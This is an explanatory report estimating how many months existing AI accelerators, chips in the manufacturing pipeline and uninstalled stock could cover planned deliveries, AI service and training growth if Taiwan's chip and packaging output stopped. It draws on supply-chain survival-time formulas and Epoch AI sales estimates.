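# How Long Existing AI Chips and the Chip Pipeline Could Cover a Supply Cutoff

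## What a cutoff would stop and what would remain in hand

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best known. Cloud companies and AI developers install them in large numbers in data centres and use them for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over very large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Most accelerators can do both, so owners can switch them between the two.

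Most of the world's leading accelerators pass through factories in Taiwan. If those factories stopped, accelerators already in use elsewhere would keep working until they broke or their owners retired them, unlike oil or grain, which is used up. A cutoff would stop additions to the stock, and the harm would depend on how much the industry had been counting on them. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, production of AI computing power has been growing more than threefold a year. A developer whose plans assume that pace would have to carry them out on roughly the machines it owned on the day of the cutoff.

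Accelerators vary in speed, so a stock of them is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by the number of chips. One H100e is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, measured by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. A chip with twice that peak rate counts as two H100e. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory. CNAS points out that inference performance depends on how quickly a chip can move data through its memory. Two fleets with the same H100e total may therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

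### From blank wafer to running machine

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, build up circuits on the wafer layer by layer, which takes months. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates nearly all leading accelerators. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on its 5 nanometre (nm) and 3 nm process families, with the smaller number marking the newer generation. Wafers still in a fab are called wafers in process. TSMC holds them, mostly in Taiwan, with some in Arizona.

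Each finished wafer carries dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. By the time the dies have been tested, cut and made ready for packaging, they usually belong to the chip designer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's estimates of chip components, counts a die as Nvidia's inventory once Nvidia receives it from TSMC. The die may not travel far, because TSMC also does the packaging. A designer can also deliberately store finished dies to package later, in what is called a die bank.

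High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked so that data can flow in and out very fast. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes the rest. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) describes Taiwan as a core base for Micron's HBM. Chip designers buy some HBM before they need it, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up most of the raw materials that Nvidia holds for its data-centre GPUs.

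Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the die and the HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring that links them with short, dense connections. Ordinary packaging can't fit the connections closely enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Packaging can't begin until the HBM is on hand, and a failed attempt can ruin both the die and the memory. Half-packaged accelerators therefore tie up every expensive component. Nvidia's are recorded in its accounts but are physically located in another company's plant.

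After final testing, the accelerator is a finished good, ready for sale. The pipeline is everything from the start of the wafer to that sale. Who owns the goods along the way depends on the designer. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon has used Marvell and Alchip for Trainium. Because these outside partners oversee manufacturing, Epoch AI treats Google's and Amazon's own inventories as uninformative about the chips.

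A finished accelerator still has to be built into a server before it can be used. Server makers mount it on a board with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and fit the boards into racks. Many of these firms are Taiwanese, though they do not do all their assembly in Taiwan. Tung describes Foxconn, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec moving AI server work from the US–Mexico border region into Texas. Parts from Taiwan are used throughout this stage. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. An accelerator that has already left Taiwan could therefore sit in a Texas plant waiting for a much cheaper component.

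The racks then go to a data centre, where the owner is usually a cloud company or an AI developer. Delivered stock means all the accelerators that makers have sold or shipped so far. Operating stock means only those that have power and a network connection and are in use. The difference between the two includes machines still in crates, machines in halls that don't have electricity yet, and machines that owners have switched off for good. After a cutoff, crews could still install the usable machines in this group.

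### The reference cutoff

The reference case assumes that Taiwan's output of advanced logic chips and advanced packaging stops in a single day and does not resume. Real events would be messier, with partial damage and partial recovery, but assuming a complete stop makes it possible to see how much each stock could contribute.

The case has two variants. In the ports-closed variant, buyers lose all goods in Taiwan on the day of the cutoff, finished or not. A blockade or a war would come close to this. In the ports-open variant, the factories stop working but ships and aircraft still leave, so finished goods on the island reach their buyers. An example would be an earthquake that wrecked the plants but spared the harbours and airports.

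| Stock | Usual holder | Main location | Ports closed | Ports open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in process | TSMC | Taiwan, some in Arizona | Only Arizona's wafers survive | Taiwan's wafers stay unfinished |
| Die bank and dies awaiting packaging | Chip designer or its partner | Mostly Taiwan | Mostly lost | Stranded without packaging |
| HBM not yet attached | Memory maker or chip designer | South Korea, Taiwan | Stock outside Taiwan survives | Survives, with few places to attach it |
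| Half-packaged accelerators | Chip designer or its partner | Taiwan | Lost | Stay unfinished |
| Finished accelerators and servers | Chip designer, server maker or buyer | Taiwan, Mexico, United States, in transit | Only goods already abroad survive | All can ship |
| Delivered, not yet installed | Data-centre owner | Mostly outside Taiwan | Survives | Survives |
| Operating stock | Data-centre owner | Mostly outside Taiwan | Keeps running | Keeps running |

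The two variants differ almost entirely in the finished goods row, because opening the ports would do little to make half-made wafers usable. The HBM in South Korea remains available in both variants, but it is close to useless in either unless someone outside Taiwan can package it.

### Why Taiwan is the usual case

Taiwan probably has more than 80% of the world's capacity to make the chips that go into accelerators, though there is no current official figure. This result comes from multiplying the central figures of two estimates. Epoch AI put TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below at about 90%, with a range of 85% to 95%. Tung, who is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, writes that Taiwan held more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity in late 2025 and a still larger share of its advanced output.

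Other published figures measure slightly different things. The familiar 92% for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic, which Akimitsu (2026) cites in *Artificial Intelligence*, comes from a 2021 study. The market researcher TrendForce, whose figures Tung reproduces, gives Taiwan only 68% of advanced capacity in 2021 and forecasts 56% for 2030. TrendForce counts every process from 16 nm down, which includes many fabs that could not make a current accelerator.

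Packaging is the tighter constraint. TSMC does about 90% of CoWoS-type packaging (TrendForce, cited in Akimitsu), and all of its advanced-packaging sites were in Taiwan as of December 2025 (Tung). The new factories in Arizona do not yet change this. TSMC's first fab there makes 4 nm chips, and in July 2026 it produced some of its first GB300 GPUs for Nvidia, which were then flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). TSMC aims to have advanced packaging running in Arizona before 2029 (SemiMedia, *TSMC targets 2029 advanced packaging plant in Arizona to support AI demand*, 2026). The newest designs, including Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, need 3 nm wafers, which TSMC aims to produce in volume in Arizona in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, December 5, 2026).

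AI chip production depends heavily on packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, PCs and other products. The advanced fabs outside Taiwan therefore have very roughly the nominal capacity that accelerators used that year, but a design made for TSMC's process cannot simply be moved to Samsung's or Intel's. The Arizona fab can run TSMC designs, but almost nobody could package the dies it made.

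### Why "how many months?" has three answers

People who ask how long the chips would last may have any of three things in mind.

"Months of deliveries" measures how long new accelerators could keep reaching data centres at the rate planned before the cutoff, which matters to a data-centre builder with empty halls to fill. It depends on how many accelerators had already left the factories and how much of the pipeline could still be finished. It also depends directly on whether ports are open or closed.

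Months of service is how long the available stock could meet demand for AI use before demand outgrew it. The operating stock would provide most of that service, and how long it lasted would depend on how fast demand rose. Deliveries could stop well before users noticed. The period would also end gradually. According to CNAS, AI companies that are short of computing power tighten usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a lower-quality product. Each of these makes the stock last longer but leaves users or the company worse off, so any figure for months of service has to come with a stated level of rationing.

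Months of training growth is how long the largest training runs could keep growing on trend without new supply. One run uses only part of a developer's fleet, so the developer can enlarge the next by taking accelerators away from inference or smaller experiments. This adds months of training growth but reduces months of service. The two figures therefore cannot simply be added, because an estimate that credits the same accelerators to both counts them twice.

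### A market that was already short

A cutoff in late 2026 would have hit an industry with little spare capacity. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, according to CNAS, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that supply would not catch up with demand until 2027. Packaging was also short. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom* cites a gap of about 20% between CoWoS supply and demand in June 2026. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) still described shortages at Nvidia and other AI chipmakers.

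The price of old hardware is perhaps better evidence of how little stood idle, because customers would be unlikely to pay more for a three-year-old chip if good ones were sitting unused. Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to data CNAS collected. Anthropic had tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Meta could not get new servers fast enough and planned to keep some older data centres running longer than intended. Companies would turn to both measures after a cutoff, but some had already used part of the relief these measures offer.

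The tightest constraint differs from company to company, however, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Such a company may own accelerators that it cannot yet power, which would serve as a reserve after a cutoff. This reserve is probably not large relative to the fleet because, as CNAS also observes, a company that expects to run out of power has less reason to buy chips.

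## How to calculate how long a stock lasts

Car makers had to work out how long their stocks of parts would last well before AI developers did. The 2011 floods in Thailand disrupted one of Ford's second-tier suppliers (a supplier to its suppliers), and Ford had to idle one of its most profitable product lines worldwide. David Simchi-Levi, then at MIT, worked with Ford for three years on a way to find such weak points in advance. *From Superstorms to Factory Fires*, a Harvard Business Review article that MIT News summarised, described the method for managers. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) later presented the full mathematical model.

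They started from the premise that nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster well. The damage from losing a plant often depends on how long it is gone, whatever the cause, so a firm can estimate that damage without predicting events such as floods. For much the same reason, the reference cutoff does not specify a cause.

### Time to survive and time to recover

Time to recover is how long a lost source takes to return to full function. Simchi-Levi and colleagues modeled Ford's supply chain as a network in which each node was a part or a process at one site. They removed a node for its time to recover and computed Ford's best response, which could include moving inventory, switching suppliers or idling some plants to keep others running. The node's impact was the output Ford still lost. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 had no impact and 408 had a very high impact. A site's impact was unrelated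 to how much Ford spent there, and one of the high-impact parts was a cheap sensor.

The recovery times were the weak point. Ford took them from past experience and from its buyers and suppliers, and suppliers tended to be optimistic because they knew that a manufacturer would not accept a long recovery time. Simchi-Levi explains this problem in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* and describes a second measure, time to survive, that doesn't need the supplier's estimate. It is the longest period for which supply can match demand after a source is lost.

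To compute it, the researchers turned the calculation around. The original program fixed the length of the stoppage and minimised the loss. The new one allows no loss and maximises the length. With a single product the answer fits on one line. Suppose a firm holds s units, customers want d units a month, and surviving plants can make c units a month. After t months the firm has had s + ct units to sell and customers have wanted dt. The two are equal at

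T = s / (d − c)

A hypothetical stock of 600 units, with demand of 100 a month, would last 6 months if no other plant existed and 10 months if another plant could make 40 a month. If the other plant could meet all the demand, the stock would never run out.

A firm then compares its survival time with the source's recovery time. If the survival time is shorter, the firm runs short for the difference; otherwise, its customers notice nothing. Many of Ford's suppliers had survival times of less than a week, while a few exceeded 50 weeks. Where survival time was long, a 30% error in the recovery time hardly mattered, so Ford could save its detailed questions for suppliers with short survival times.

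Recovery can also take far longer than the stoppage. Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) describes work with the car-parts maker Denso, which found that a 10-day interruption at a wafer plant could take six to twelve months to recover from. In the reference cutoff, Taiwan's output never comes back, so only the time to survive needs calculating. The three answers in months are times to survive for three kinds of demand: planned deliveries, AI use and the trend in the largest training runs.

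### Days of inventory

Days of inventory, a ratio calculated from company accounts, appears to show how long a stock would last. SPSCC's *LO 7.5 Examine the Efficiency of Inventory Management Using Financial Ratios* defines it as average inventory divided by the average daily cost of goods sold. A hypothetical company with $10 billion of inventory and a cost of goods sold of $100 million per day has 100 days of inventory.

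The chip shortage of 2021 shows that such figures can mislead if taken literally. Eight large makers of automotive and industrial chips all reported at least 75 days of stock while their customers were running short, according to figures collected by EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) found that the median buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. A two- or three-week plant shutdown abroad could therefore stop an American factory.

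Both sets of figures can be right. A chip maker's inventory includes raw materials and half-made goods, and may consist largely of chips that aren't in short supply. The buyers reported on finished parts they needed.

Sales growth also makes this calculation overstate how long a stock will last. Suppose a company's closing inventory equals 100 days of its average costs over the past year, and its sales volume has been growing 2.5-fold a year. By the closing day, it is selling about 1.5 times as fast as its average for the year, so the inventory would last only about 65 days at that rate, or about 61 days if sales keep growing at the same pace.

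### Little's law

Chip factories rarely publish how many wafers they have in process. Little's law makes it possible to estimate the number from two things that are easier to find, the output rate and the cycle time:

units in process = output rate × cycle time

John Little proved the general result, which applies to any queue, in 1961. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average, so a wafer takes an average of 45 days to get through. By the same rule, a plant that finishes 1,000 wafers a day and takes 90 days to make each one has about 90,000 in process.

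The proof uses a graph of the number of units in the factory over time. Let A be the area under the curve over a period of length P, so the average number in process is A/P. Each unit adds one to the curve's height for as long as it is in the factory, so A is also the total time that all the units spent there. If N units passed through, each spent A/N on average. Multiplying the flow, N/P, by that average gives A/P, the average number in process.

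Little's law holds exactly for averages over a past period. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) describes it as a tool for measuring, not forecasting. Little and Graves explain that for a factory that never empties, the usual version with output and cycle time is only approximate. It requires that the amount in process and its average age stay roughly level over the period, and that every unit that enters comes out. AI chip production is growing, so the amount in process doesn't stay level, and some wafers are scrapped, so not every unit comes out.

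Growth causes only a modest error in the Little's law estimate. If wafer starts grow 2.5-fold a year and the cycle time is three months, the factory contains about 12% more wafers than current output multiplied by cycle time. The extra wafers are for the larger deliveries planned for the coming months, so if every wafer could still be finished, a three-month pipeline would cover three months of planned deliveries, however fast those were growing. In the reference cutoff, most wafers can't be finished, so Little's law instead estimates what the industry has lost.

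### Months of deliveries

Let B be the buffer, meaning the accelerators that can still reach data centres after the cutoff, in H100e. Let F be the planned delivery rate on the day of the cutoff, in H100e a year. If the plan was flat, the buffer lasts

T = B / F

This is the single-product formula for time to survive with no surviving plant. T comes out in years, and multiplying by 12 gives months.

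AI companies do not plan flat deliveries, however. If deliveries were due to grow at a continuous rate g, the planned rate at time t is F multiplied by e^(gt). (For growth by some factor each year, g is the natural logarithm of that factor, so 2.5-fold growth means g = 0.92.) The planned deliveries from the cutoff to time T add up to (F/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Setting that sum equal to B and solving for T gives

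T = ln(1 + gB/F) / g

*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) derived this formula for mineral resources and called the result the exponential expiration time. The formula also holds when g is negative, provided the expression inside the logarithm is positive. If that expression is not positive, the buffer is larger than all planned deliveries combined.

The table applies the formula to invented buffers, each given in months at the cutoff-day rate.

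| Buffer (B/F) | Flat deliveries | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 24 months | 24.0 | 13.6 | 11.5 |

Simple division works for small buffers because growth hardly changes how long they last, but growth matters a great deal for large ones. At 2.5-fold growth, a buffer of 24 months' worth lasts less than three times as long as one of six months' worth.

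### Months of service

This formula sets the whole working stock against growing demand.

Call the operating stock on the day of the cutoff K. The pipeline, including accelerators delivered but not yet installed, adds a fraction p, which raises the stock to K(1 + p). Chips then fail or retire at a continuous rate d, so at time t the stock is K(1 + p)e^(−dt). On the day of the cutoff, users and developers occupy a share u of the operating stock, or uK. Demand for AI work grows at rate g, which in this formula refers to demand and no longer to deliveries. Better software and models reduce the computing needed for each unit of work at rate e. (This e is a growth rate. In expressions such as e^(−dt) the letter is the usual mathematical constant.) The computing needed at time t is therefore uK multiplied by e^((g − e)t). Service lasts until the need equals the stock:

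T = ln((1 + p)/u) / (g − e + d)

The numerator measures the room to grow and the denominator measures how fast that room disappears.

In an example with invented values, the pipeline adds 20% to the existing stock, users occupy 80% of that stock's capacity, demand triples each year, efficiency doubles each year and 5% of chips are lost each year. The enlarged stock is 1.5 times what users need on the first day. After a year, demand has tripled and efficiency has doubled, so users need 1.5 times as much computing as they did at the start. The stock would therefore last exactly 12 months if no chips were lost. Chip losses shorten this to 10.7 months.

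The answer is very sensitive to the growth rates because the denominator, g − e, is a small difference between two large numbers. An estimate of how long a stock lasts therefore can't be much more accurate than the estimate of g − e. If demand grew fourfold a year, the same stock would last 6.5 months. At 2.5-fold growth it would last 17.8 months. If demand only doubled each year, efficiency gains would cancel the growth, and the stock would last about eight years.

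If the denominator is zero, the computing needed and the stock change at the same rate, so a stock that is sufficient at the start lasts indefinitely. If the denominator is negative, the spare share of such a stock grows over time, and the formula gives a negative number, which should be read as "no shortage". If u is greater than 1 + p, customers already want more than the enlarged fleet can supply, so service is short from the first day. With a negative denominator, the formula then gives the time until the shortage ends.

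A fleet can be full in practice even when its average use is well below 100%, because demand varies over the day and operators need spare machines for repairs. It is therefore safest to measure u against the capacity that operators can actually use.

### Months of training growth

Suppose the largest training run occupies a share s0 of the operating stock on the day of the cutoff, and that its developers could raise this to at most s1 of the enlarged stock. The run could then grow from s0K to s1(1 + p)K. If training compute had been growing by a factor G each year, the trend would reach that ceiling when s0 multiplied by G^T equals s1(1 + p), so

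T = ln(s1(1 + p)/s0) / ln G

As an invented example, suppose the largest training run goes from using 10% of the stock to 40%, with a pipeline equal to 20% of the stock and fourfold yearly growth in training compute. The trend then continues for 13.6 months, 12 from the larger share and 1.6 from the pipeline. Because growth is so fast, even a large pipeline adds little time for training.

The formula assumes that training runs do not get longer. Training for twice as long on the same chips doubles the computing in a run, which would add six months at this growth rate. The formula also leaves out chip losses. Adding a loss rate d of 5% a year to the denominator shortens the result from 13.6 months to 13.1.

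Counting the same accelerators toward both training and service can overstate how long a stock lasts. The same invented fleet has 100 accelerators, 80 of them busy, including 10 on the largest run, and the pipeline brings 20 more. Calculated separately, the stock covers service for 10.7 months and training growth for 13.6. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year while all other work keeps growing as before, the two together fill the fleet after 7.9 months. The run then has only about a fifth of the stock, and it can reach 40% only if its owners take accelerators away from users.

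### Testing the assumptions

All three formulas assume the buffer is ready on the first day. Simchi-Levi and colleagues similarly assumed that processing times were negligible compared with the length of the disruption, which they considered a reasonable assumption for many severe events. That assumption is less reasonable for accelerators, because finishing and installing them can take a considerable part of the period the buffer is supposed to cover.

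A buffer of 600 accelerators would cover six months of planned deliveries at 100 a month if all of them were ready to ship. If only 200 are ready now and the other 400 will leave a server plant after four months, deliveries stop at the end of the second month and resume two months later, so the strict time to survive is two months. Shipping 50 a month from the start would avoid the complete stop, but deliveries would fall short of the plan immediately.

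Late arrival reduces months of service less, up to a point. In the example above, the spare fifth of the operating stock can absorb growth for 5.9 months by itself. If the pipeline accelerators come into use before then, service still lasts the full 10.7 months. Any that come into use later leave a shortage from the time the spare capacity runs out until they arrive.

The parts also have to match, because in the Ford model the scarcest part limits the output of each node. If an accelerator needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, 1,000 dies and 2,400 stacks (again, invented numbers) make 300 accelerators and leave 400 dies over. Adding up the value of the two stocks, as a balance sheet does, would hide this mismatch. The model also counts parts from different suppliers together only if they do the same job. The US Department of Commerce similarly concluded from the 2021 shortage that chips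 are best thought of as many products, each with its own supply chain. So B should count only the accelerators that somebody can complete with every part they need, including the cheapest part of the server.

An industry-wide total can still be too high, because one company may hold the dies while a competitor holds the memory. Estimates can also rely too much on backup suppliers. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that a supplier that fails one firm has probably failed others too, and all of them will turn to the same alternatives.

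Higher prices would make the stock last longer. Bartlett assumed that consumption grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone and then falls to zero, but in a real shortage sellers would raise prices and some customers would use less. Suppose a price rise cuts demand by a fifth on the day of the cutoff and demand then grows as before. In the service example, u falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the stock lasts 16.6 months instead of 10.7.

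The price rise needed depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price goes up by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, another invented figure, prices would have to rise by 56%. If customers had few alternatives and the elasticity were 0.2, prices would have to roughly triple. As with any other rationing, the extra 5.9 months would come from work that customers stopped doing.

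## Sales records of chips sold and chips running

The formulas require the number of accelerators that exist and the number that are running. No chipmaker publishes either number in full. Epoch AI's database of chip sales is the most complete public estimate of how many exist. Using it to estimate how many are running requires an assumption about how long installation takes.

### From revenue to chips

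Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its average price. The main uncertainty is the price. Analysts and reporters have put an H100 at anything from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some quote the bare chip and others a share of a finished server.

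Nvidia has given outsiders one good way to check the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs, not counting sales to China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. The total numbers of GPUs nearly agree, but each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's figures would add close to a million H100e to the model's total.

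Revenue is less useful for estimating the other designers' chip sales. AMD reports one data-centre revenue figure covering both ordinary processors and AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the split, starting from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom and does not disclose how many. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid Broadcom about $12 billion for TPUs in 2025 and divides this by prices estimated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The newest model in that estimate, the TPU v7, costs Broadcom roughly $5,000 to make and sells to Google for roughly $12,000.

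The main evidence for Amazon's Trainium2 is one sentence in a February 2026 earnings release, which put the number "landed" at 1.4 million. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI weighed analysts' estimates and settled on about 800,000 for 2025. The US Commerce Department gave 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

Such estimates can change substantially. Epoch AI had inferred a total of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from the size of Amazon's data centres, then cut that figure by more than 40% after Amazon's disclosure. Two months earlier, new assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying, and at what margin, had raised the estimated computing power of the TPU stock by 36%, although the estimated number of chips hardly changed.

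Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction. The world total should be more reliable than the estimate for one chip in one quarter because some errors cancel, but a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would skew the estimates for many quarters in the same direction. Chips from designers outside the database, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, probably add less than 10% to the total.

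A uniform percentage error in the series cancels out when the stock of chips waiting to go into data centres is divided by the planned rate of delivery. If every figure were a quarter too high, both would be a quarter too high, and the result would be the same number of months. Errors in the growth rate or the installation lag would change the result.

### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e, using Nvidia figures that ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), which covered all of 2025, put the total at about 20 million at the end of the year, up from about 16 million a quarter earlier. Designers therefore sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025.

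Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026). Epoch AI's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth at 3.3-fold a year.

The two figures hardly conflict, because the older trend starts in 2022 and so includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and quarterly sales grew about sixfold. In the underlying sales table, designers sold about 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 0.53 million in the last quarter of 2023. Going by the later totals, they sold 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. That is growth of 3.5-fold a year from the end of 2022, but only 2.7-fold a year from the end of 2023. The older trend may also be a little too steep because the database has no entries for AMD, Amazon or Huawei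 before 2024, and those three supplied roughly 25% of the computing power it records for the first quarter of that year.

For a cutoff in late 2026, 2.5-fold growth is the better guide to what buyers expected. It is lower than the more than threefold growth that CNAS gave for production. Growth may have slowed further. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could also explain it. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026. Broadcom, Google's supplier, had no such lull. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power of the quarter before.

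If quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from the 4 million H100e of late 2025, they would be about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026 and 10 million in the fourth. The delivered stock would then reach about 39 million at the end of September and 49 million at the end of December. These are extrapolations from rounded figures. The December total would be 45 million if sales grew twofold a year and 53 million if they grew threefold. Broadcom's 2 million would be somewhat over 25% of world sales in the quarter it covers, which is believable if Nvidia still has around 60%.

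### Chips sold but not yet running

Epoch AI mostly counts a chip as sold when its vendor books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the vendor's immediate customer. That customer may be a server maker, in which case the chip must still be assembled into a server, shipped and installed before it can run. The count excludes unsold chips that Nvidia still holds.

So part of the delivered stock is with server makers. They would normally carry it as inventory, and anyone who adds that inventory to Epoch AI's total counts the same accelerators twice. By Little's law, at 10 million H100e a quarter, each month that chips spend between the vendor and the data centre adds about 3.3 million H100e to the stock on assembly lines or in transit. These are the delivered chips most exposed to a cutoff. If the ports closed, those in Taiwanese assembly plants would be lost, even though the sales records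 already list them as delivered.

Installing the chips also takes time. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it. Epoch AI reports that by late 2025 this gap had shrunk to weeks. These figures exclude any time the chips spent at a server maker before reaching CoreWeave.

To estimate operating stock from sales, Josh You, who also wrote the May analysis, assumed a fixed lag between a chip's sale and its operation. With a lag of one quarter, the accelerators running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from September, assumes a lag between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about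 one. The table also applies his rule to the 2026 extrapolation.

| Million H100e | Delivered | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| End of 2026, extrapolated | 49 | 39 | 31 |

Nobody has counted the world's running AI chips directly. Epoch AI tracks many large data centres, but together they hold a minority of the stock. Amazon's Trainium2 chips allow a rough test of the lag between delivery and use. Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million of them were online at two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, at the end of 2025. Amazon had received about 1.4 million by then, some 650,000 of them in the second half of the year. If installation took two quarters, only about 750,000 would have been running anywhere, fewer than the estimate for those two campuses alone. If it took one quarter, a little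 over 1 million would have been running, just enough to match the estimate.

This is only weak evidence for the shorter lag. "Landed" may have meant installed, in which case Amazon had received more than 1.4 million chips, and the Mississippi campus may not be all Trainium2. Amazon was also filling purpose-built sites with its own chips for one large customer, Anthropic. A company that buys racks from a server maker and rents space in someone else's building could easily take longer to get its chips running.

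The lag between a chip's sale and its entry into service determines how long new machines would keep coming online after a cutoff. If the lag is one quarter, vendors have already sold all the machines due to start in the three months after the cutoff, so crews could keep switching them on at the planned pace for that long. If it is two quarters, they could continue for six months. Both figures assume that the machines are outside Taiwan or can leave it, and that the cheap parts needed to finish them are on hand.

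The lag also determines p, the number of uninstalled machines as a fraction of the operating stock, in the months-of-service formula. On the 2025 figures, p is 25% with a one-quarter lag and 67% with a two-quarter lag. The hypothetical service in the earlier example lasted 10.7 months with p at 20%. It would last 11.7 months at 25% and 19.3 months at 67%. A slow installer looks well protected in this calculation only because it had been using fewer of the chips it had already bought.

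### Chips waiting for power

An electricity shortage can turn a delay of weeks into a much longer one. CNAS noted that Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. An accelerator adds nothing to the operating stock until a grid connection or a generator is ready to power it, and a chip cutoff would not make either ready sooner.

According to Epoch AI, a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, supplies 2.5 H100e and draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment. At that rate, the 4 million H100e gap between delivered and running stock at the end of 2025 (with a one-quarter lag) would need about 3.3 gigawatts before cooling, or around two-thirds of New York City's average power use.

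An owner with new chips but no new power can use them by unplugging old ones. A kilowatt powering H100s supplies about 0.7 H100e, while a kilowatt powering GB200s supplies about 1.2. Where a hall can house and cool the new racks, the swap therefore raises its computing power by roughly three-quarters. The gain is well short of the new chips' full capacity because the swap idles old chips that still work. The owner would get the rest of that capacity later, because power projects would keep finishing after chips stopped arriving. Chips waiting for power therefore belong in the buffer, but they should be counted from the date their power is due, not the date of the cutoff.

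### Owners, locations and losses

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The division among companies is less certain than the total. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI splits that share among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending.

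OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the accelerators they use, mainly from large cloud companies. One of these suppliers, Google, also needs accelerators for its own models. How many accelerators either developer could use after a cutoff would therefore depend on its contracts and, once those ended, on how many its suppliers kept for themselves.

Companies often build data centres abroad, so ownership is a poor guide to where chips are. Epoch AI uses customs records to locate them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. Most of the stock is therefore under American jurisdiction. An estimate of what American developers could use should leave out the Chinese share.

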